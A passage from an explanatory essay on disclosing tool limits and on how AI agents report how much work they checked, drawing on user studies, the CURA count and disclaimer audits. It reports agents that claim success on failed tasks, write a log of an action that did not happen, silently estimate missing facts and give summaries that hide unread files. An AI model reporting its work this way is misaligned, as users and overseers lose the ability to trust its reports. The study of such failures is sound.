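and if r and m are both 50% and a is 70%, that is 17.5%. These numbers are illustrative. Making everybody read the warning would raise the result only to 35%, because half of the readers would still have forgotten it. A maker who wants to do better has to work on memory and action too, or reduce the number of people who need the warning by extending the tool's coverage.

This is a good argument against relying on manuals, but not against stating limits at all. Someone has to write a limit down before a trainer can teach it, a hospital can plan around it or a designer can put it on a display. Knowing that the car might not avoid the object is also unlikely to have hurt the 72% of Victor's drivers who avoided it.

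### If users hear about too many limits

A long list of limits could lead some people to stop using a useful tool and others to stop reading and miss the one limit that mattered. Makers also worry that disclosing limits will make the tool look worse, which the chatbot experiment partly confirms. People who learned what the feature importance chart could not show gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail than the baseline group did. The rating recovered when people used the full Navigator, which also supplied the missing information.

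The cruise control experiment suggests that warning users about problems lowers their trust only temporarily. Drivers who heard about problems that never occurred trusted the system less at first, but their trust then rose steadily, as it did among correctly informed drivers. Trust fell only among drivers given the idealised description, and it did not recover. The thesis concludes that makers should not hide potential problems, and that more information is better in the long run. Leaving out the limits may therefore help a maker sell a system at first but lead people to stop using it later.

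But everyone in the experiment had to keep driving with the system. An owner who distrusts it after reading the manual can switch it off and miss the good experiences that would restore her trust. The experiment cannot show how many owners would switch it off.

Warnings that discourage people from using a tool do more harm the worse those people manage without it. In the earlier example of a tool that covers 40% of hazards, a person finds 80 of 100 hazards without the tool, 38 if she hands it the whole job, and 92 if she knows its coverage. Compared with knowing its coverage, she misses 12 more hazards if a warning puts her off the tool and 54 more if she keeps her wrong belief about what it checks. But if she could find only 30 hazards without help, abandoning the tool would be worse than trusting it completely.

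Makers can also keep the list of limits short. Xuan and colleagues advise against presenting every limit at the start, because users would have to work out which ones matter to them. Makers could sensibly start with the limits that affect common or serious hazards and that many users get wrong. A car manual should therefore give more space to the blind-spot monitor's poor detection of bicycles, which many owners in the AAA survey got wrong, than to the effect of glare on automatic braking, which few got wrong.

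Readers may take a short list of what a tool misses as complete. Someone who learns that a monitor misses bicycles and very fast cars may conclude that it detects everything else, just as readers of fact-checked headlines kept trusting unstamped ones after the policy was explained. It would help to also state what the tool covers and that it checks for nothing else. The baseline result suggests that makers should not rely on that statement alone, so they probably need to list what the tool misses too.

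### If disclosure shifts the blame

After an accident, a maker can point to the page of the manual that mentioned the limit. The user then takes the blame for a failure that the maker understood better and could have prevented more easily. This gives makers a reason to print every conceivable limit, since a longer list protects them better even if it makes the important warnings harder to find.

The law on who pays for an accident varies by country, but the experiments bear on what a maker can fairly expect of drivers. If more than a quarter of trained drivers hit an object in front of them, a maker cannot reasonably assume that training will make drivers catch whatever the car misses. Individual drivers may still be at fault, for example if they were looking at a phone. But when many attentive people make the same mistake, the maker can foresee it and should design for it.

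If makers kept quiet about a tool's limits, users would face the same hazard and be less able to avoid it. A written limit can also count against the maker or an employer, because it shows what they knew. For example, if a triage program's label says it covers only two conditions, a hospital that let the program decide which X-rays nobody needed to read could hardly claim that the label had misled it.

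Regulators could reduce the incentive for long lists by asking makers to show that users understand the limits, not just that a document includes them. Xuan and colleagues recommend that researchers who evaluate explanations include questions that the explanation cannot answer, with "cannot tell" as an option. The same test would work for a monitor. Before selling one, a maker could show drivers a picture of a dark warning light and ask whether there is a car in the next lane, whether there is a cyclist, and whether the light gives them any way to know. It could repeat the questions after three months of use, when drivers are likely to have forgotten limits they haven't encountered. Having to publish the results would give makers a reason to find wording that people remember, and buyers could compare how well owners understood each monitor.

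## What AI assistants and agents say about how much they checked

What an AI assistant checks changes with every task. It might read all of a four-page letter but only the first part of a 400-page report, and its summaries of the two could sound equally sure. A carmaker can test whether drivers understand what a blind-spot monitor covers because that coverage stays much the same from year to year. An assistant's user can't look up in a manual which pages it will skip, so she finds out mainly from the assistant's own account of what it did.

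She depends on that account even more with an *AI agent*, a language model connected to software that lets it open files, browse websites or run programs over many steps. People often do something else while an agent works, then come back to a finished result and a short summary. The model writes the summary too, and it can write "I checked all the files" whether or not it opened them.

### How a summary can overstate the work

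An agent may stop reading partway through a document or web page and still give an answer that looks complete. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to collect every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. Five of the ten attempts produced a wrong list, mostly because the agent did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already on the screen.

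An agent may also end its search without finding what it needs. In another task, participants asked what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

Sometimes an agent reads only a sample but describes the whole set. Suppose it reads 200 of 5,000 customer comments, chosen at random, and reports that customers mostly complain about late deliveries. The sample is large enough to support that. But if five of the 5,000 comments describe an injury, there is about an 82% chance that the sample includes none of them. A report that "customers raised no safety problems" would then be badly misleading.

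A program can pass every test and still have a fault that none of them could reveal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a billing program that ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. If none of the tests includes a refund, the program passes them all. A report that all tests passed is then true, but it doesn't show that refunds work.

Finally, a summary can fail to mention that the agent skipped a step, or include a step that never happened. One of Magentic-UI's logs recorded that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, but the website showed only two items.

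That log was false, but most of the other summaries could contain only true sentences, so a user who checked them line by line would find nothing wrong.

### Claims of completion

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) counted how often an agent claimed to have finished a task it had failed. The agent attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer and failed 71. In 64 of the failed runs (90%), it ended by claiming success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. It never reported a failure, and the other seven runs ended because it ran out of steps or a content filter stopped it.

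The agent also claimed success in 267 of the runs that did succeed, so its claims were right 81% of the time. Because its overall success rate was 80%, a user who read the claim learned almost nothing about whether that particular task was done.

The scoring counted anything short of a complete solution as a failure, so the 71 runs include tasks that the agent had partly finished. They probably also include tasks in which it skipped nothing but got a step wrong. The figures come from a single agent system, and others may report their failures more often. No users took part, so the result shows how accurate the reports were but not what people believed.

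### How people check a finished result

Dissanayake and colleagues studied users in an experiment published in October 2026. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the task's automatic checks. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functionality, so participants knew that defects outside that scope were possible.

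They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. The table shows what went wrong in the other 43.

| Why the defect remained | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
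| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Few participants accepted the code without further checks. Those who missed the defect usually did so because their checks could not have exposed it. Some asked the agent to check its own work, which looks like a second opinion, but the agent may overlook the same things again. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero.

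Participants gave little sign of knowing which of their solutions were wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. It also barely changed after they saw the results of their first three tasks, although the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

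Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. People seem to have had some idea of how much they had checked, but this doesn't seem to have affected how sure they were.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, though it fits the older finding that people monitor steady automation poorly.

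The experiment can't show whether the warning about the checks helped, because everybody received it. Participants fixed 75% of one kind of planted defect and 8% of another, so the overall rate depends on which defects the researchers chose. But people also trust clean test runs outside the laboratory. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those developers also assumed that an agent would follow its plan, although a plan doesn't record what the agent actually did.

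### Showing what the agent did not find

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make gaps in an agent's work easier to see. In their second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks varied between summaries, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent could not find.

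The researchers then built an interface around that list. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record of the agent's steps.

Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary record to 77% with the new interface, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one, and that the whole improvement came from accepting two correct answers they had rejected with the ordinary record. They caught errors faster with the new interface (230 seconds on average, down from 271), but when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence in it was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

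The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Presenting an agent's account more clearly makes it easier to believe, whether or not it is right.

One participant also said that they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete. Users can check a price by opening the page it came from, but to check that nothing is missing from a list, they may have to redo the whole search, which they used an agent to avoid.

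### An agent with 40 contracts

Suppose a company asks an agent to go through 40 supplier contracts and list those that renew automatically at the end of the year. Twelve are scanned images that the agent cannot read. It reads the other 28 and finds five with a renewal clause.

An AI assistant might write, "I reviewed the supplier contracts and found five that renew automatically," and then list the five names. A manager reading this cancels the ones she doesn't want and considers the job finished.

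A more useful summary would be: "I read 28 of the 40 contracts in full and found five that renew automatically. I could not read the other 12, listed below, because they are scanned images, so any of them may also renew automatically. Could you have someone read their renewal clauses this week, or send me text versions? I did not check any other terms."

If the 12 unread contracts are like the others, each has about an 18% chance of renewing automatically. The manager should then expect about two more renewals, with roughly a 91% chance of at least one. If she would want to cancel half of any she found, and each unwanted renewal costs $10,000, the expected loss from leaving the 12 unread is about $11,000. Reading them for one clause might take an afternoon.

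It matters why the agent left 12 contracts unread, as well as how many it left. Scanned contracts are probably older, and the company may have used different standard terms at the time, so the rate across all 40 could be far from 18%. A manager can take this into account only if she knows that the 12 are scans. Without the file names, she would also have to work out which 12 to read.

Without the last sentence of the better summary, she might later assume someone had already looked at the price increases in those 28 contracts.

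A third summary could list the five contracts and warn that some documents "may not have been fully processed", so the user should verify important information. The warning is true, but she could only act on it by reading all 40 contracts herself, and most people would probably ignore it.

None of the studies above compared summaries like these, so we can only guess how many managers would go on to read the 12 contracts. The better summary has an advantage over the warning in the programming experiment because it identifies each gap when the manager is about to act. That warning came at the start and did not name the requirements that the checks missed. But the better summary also makes the agent look less capable, and a buyer who compares two agents by their summaries might choose the one that always seems to finish.

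### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, and uses it in training. Anthropic states there that the document is the final authority on its intentions for Claude. According to one passage, if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". It may keep its reasons for declining part of a task to itself, but it must not hand over deliberately worse work while implying that this is the best it can do. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and calls it a good rule for people too.

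The passage seems to be mainly about a model that chooses to do less. An agent that reads 28 contracts because it cannot read the other 12 has arguably done its best, so it could satisfy the literal rule without mentioning the 12 it missed. The constitution's broader call for high standards of honesty is a better reason to expect the agent to mention them.

OpenAI sets out its expectations in the Model Spec. The edition of 27 October 2025 lists ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). The names of the 12 unread contracts are clearly information that users need. Expressing uncertainty is a weaker requirement, since an agent could meet it by writing that there might be further renewals, without revealing that it had left 12 files unread.

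These documents describe aims, which a model may not meet. Anthropic acknowledges this and promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in its *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. A count of false statements in a system card would not be enough to show how honestly an agent reports incomplete work, because a summary can mislead without containing any. Testers could also include files that the agent cannot open and publish how often its summary names them.

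### Medical disclaimers

Anthropic also warns against help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". It says, for example, that if it trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone raised an emotional topic, even when this was not in the person's interest, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. A standard medical disclaimer may be hedging in this sense, but an assistant telling a user which 12 contracts it did not read is not.

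Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* that such disclaimers have become rarer. They put 500 medical questions, based on common online searches, to models released between 2022 and 2025, and asked each question three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

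The 2022 baseline is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model added a disclaimer to 81% of its answers about mental health. But even in 2022, it added one to only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where leaving it out could be dangerous.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent audit that covers only mental health. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models and found that 11% included a disclaimer. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the models did so in fewer than 2%. The audit found no clear pattern between older and newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate varied with whether the question seemed to come from a clinician, a relative or a patient, but was never above 24%. That is far below the earlier 81%, which suggests that disclaimer rates depend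 heavily on which questions researchers ask and how they count disclaimers.

The audit also found advice to consult a professional in 85% of answers. That figure may be somewhat too high, because a language model did the counting. In a sample that people also coded, the model found such advice in 85% of answers and the human coders found it in 74%.

Neither study measured what readers believed about the answers. The decline in disclaimers is also weak evidence about whether models tell users how much they covered, since a model can add "I am not a doctor" to a thorough answer or to one that omits the main treatment.

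The audit contains one such omission. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When a patient with the disorder asked specifically about medication, 79% of answers recommended the drug. When the patient asked only what the model would recommend, 18% did, compared with 92% when a clinician asked the same open question. A patient who took the answer as a list of the main treatments would usually be missing one, and a disclaimer would not tell her which one, though there may be good reasons to leave a prescription drug to a doctor.

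### When a statement about coverage becomes clutter

A warning that appears every time carries no information about the case in hand. Let g be the share of tasks in which the agent leaves a gap, a the share of those tasks that end with a warning, and b the share of complete tasks that also end with one. Then

P(gap | warning) = ga / [ga + (1 − g)b]

If an agent leaves a gap in 20% of tasks and every summary warns of a possible gap, a reader who sees the warning should still put the chance of a gap at 20%. If the warning instead appears on 95% of incomplete tasks and 10% of complete ones, seeing it raises the chance to about 70%. Flathers and colleagues found advice to consult a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, so for the public this advice is close to a warning that appears every time.

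If an agent gives warnings only when needed, readers may assume that a summary without one is complete, just as some assumed that unlabelled headlines had been checked. With these figures, they would be wrong about only 1.4% of the tasks without a warning. If the agent gave a warning after only half of its incomplete tasks, they would be wrong about roughly 12%. If the agent states the count every time, as in "Read 40 of 40 contracts", readers don't have to interpret a missing warning, and the statement is short enough not to be a burden.

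An agent could truthfully list hundreds of other things it hadn't done, such as verifying the signatures on the contracts or checking that the suppliers still exist. Such a statement is worth including if it would change what the reader does next. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Only two of the 12 participants noticed this assumption, which was worth stating because it could affect the price. A missing recipe may not be worth mentioning, since one participant who saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes said that five was probably good enough.

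Even a well-chosen list can be hard to use. Several people who tried the interface with ticks and question marks still found the amount to check overwhelming. When it listed few or no assumptions, two participants worried that the overview was probably missing details. The right length depends partly on how serious a mistake would be, which the user often knows better than the agent.

### Whether a model knows its own coverage

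The software that runs an agent can record some facts about coverage without relying on the model's knowledge of itself, including how many files the user supplied, which ones opened, how many pages of search results came back and which tests ran. It could print "28 of 40 files read" below the summary whatever the model wrote. Failed runs often ended with a claim of success in the study by Kumar and colleagues, so this record seems a better source for such facts than the model's word.

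The record can also be wrong or incomplete. A file may open normally while the software passes only its first 50 pages to the model. If nothing marks the cut, the model can't report it, and the file will be wrongly counted as read. During long tasks, some agents condense their earlier work into notes to save space. A page the agent meant to come back to can be lost from those notes, and even an honest summary of them would then omit it.

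It is harder to know whether the agent did enough work. A search log shows which pages the agent opened but not which relevant pages it never found. Tests raise a similar problem, but a model may be able to spot a missing test without knowing whether the untested code is faulty. For example, it can find that no test included a refund by comparing the tests with the list of requirements, even if it hasn't noticed that the refund code is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems could point out untested requirements this way, but they did not test the idea.

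In one experiment, participants' ratings of how thorough they had been were a better guide to missed defects than their confidence was. Language models might also be better at describing what they did than at judging whether the result is right, but an experiment on people cannot establish that.

When an agent cannot tell how complete its work is, it can at least describe its method. A lawyer who reads "I searched two legal databases for these three phrases and read the first 50 results in each" can see what the search probably missed. The description is much less useful to someone who doesn't know what other phrases a court might have used.

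A user can also test the claim of full coverage. If the contracts manager knows that one contract has a renewal clause on page 38, she can check whether that contract is on the agent's list. If it is missing, the agent either did not read that far or overlooked the clause, and she has reason to doubt the rest of the list. If it is listed, she has good evidence about that contract but still knows very little about the other 39.
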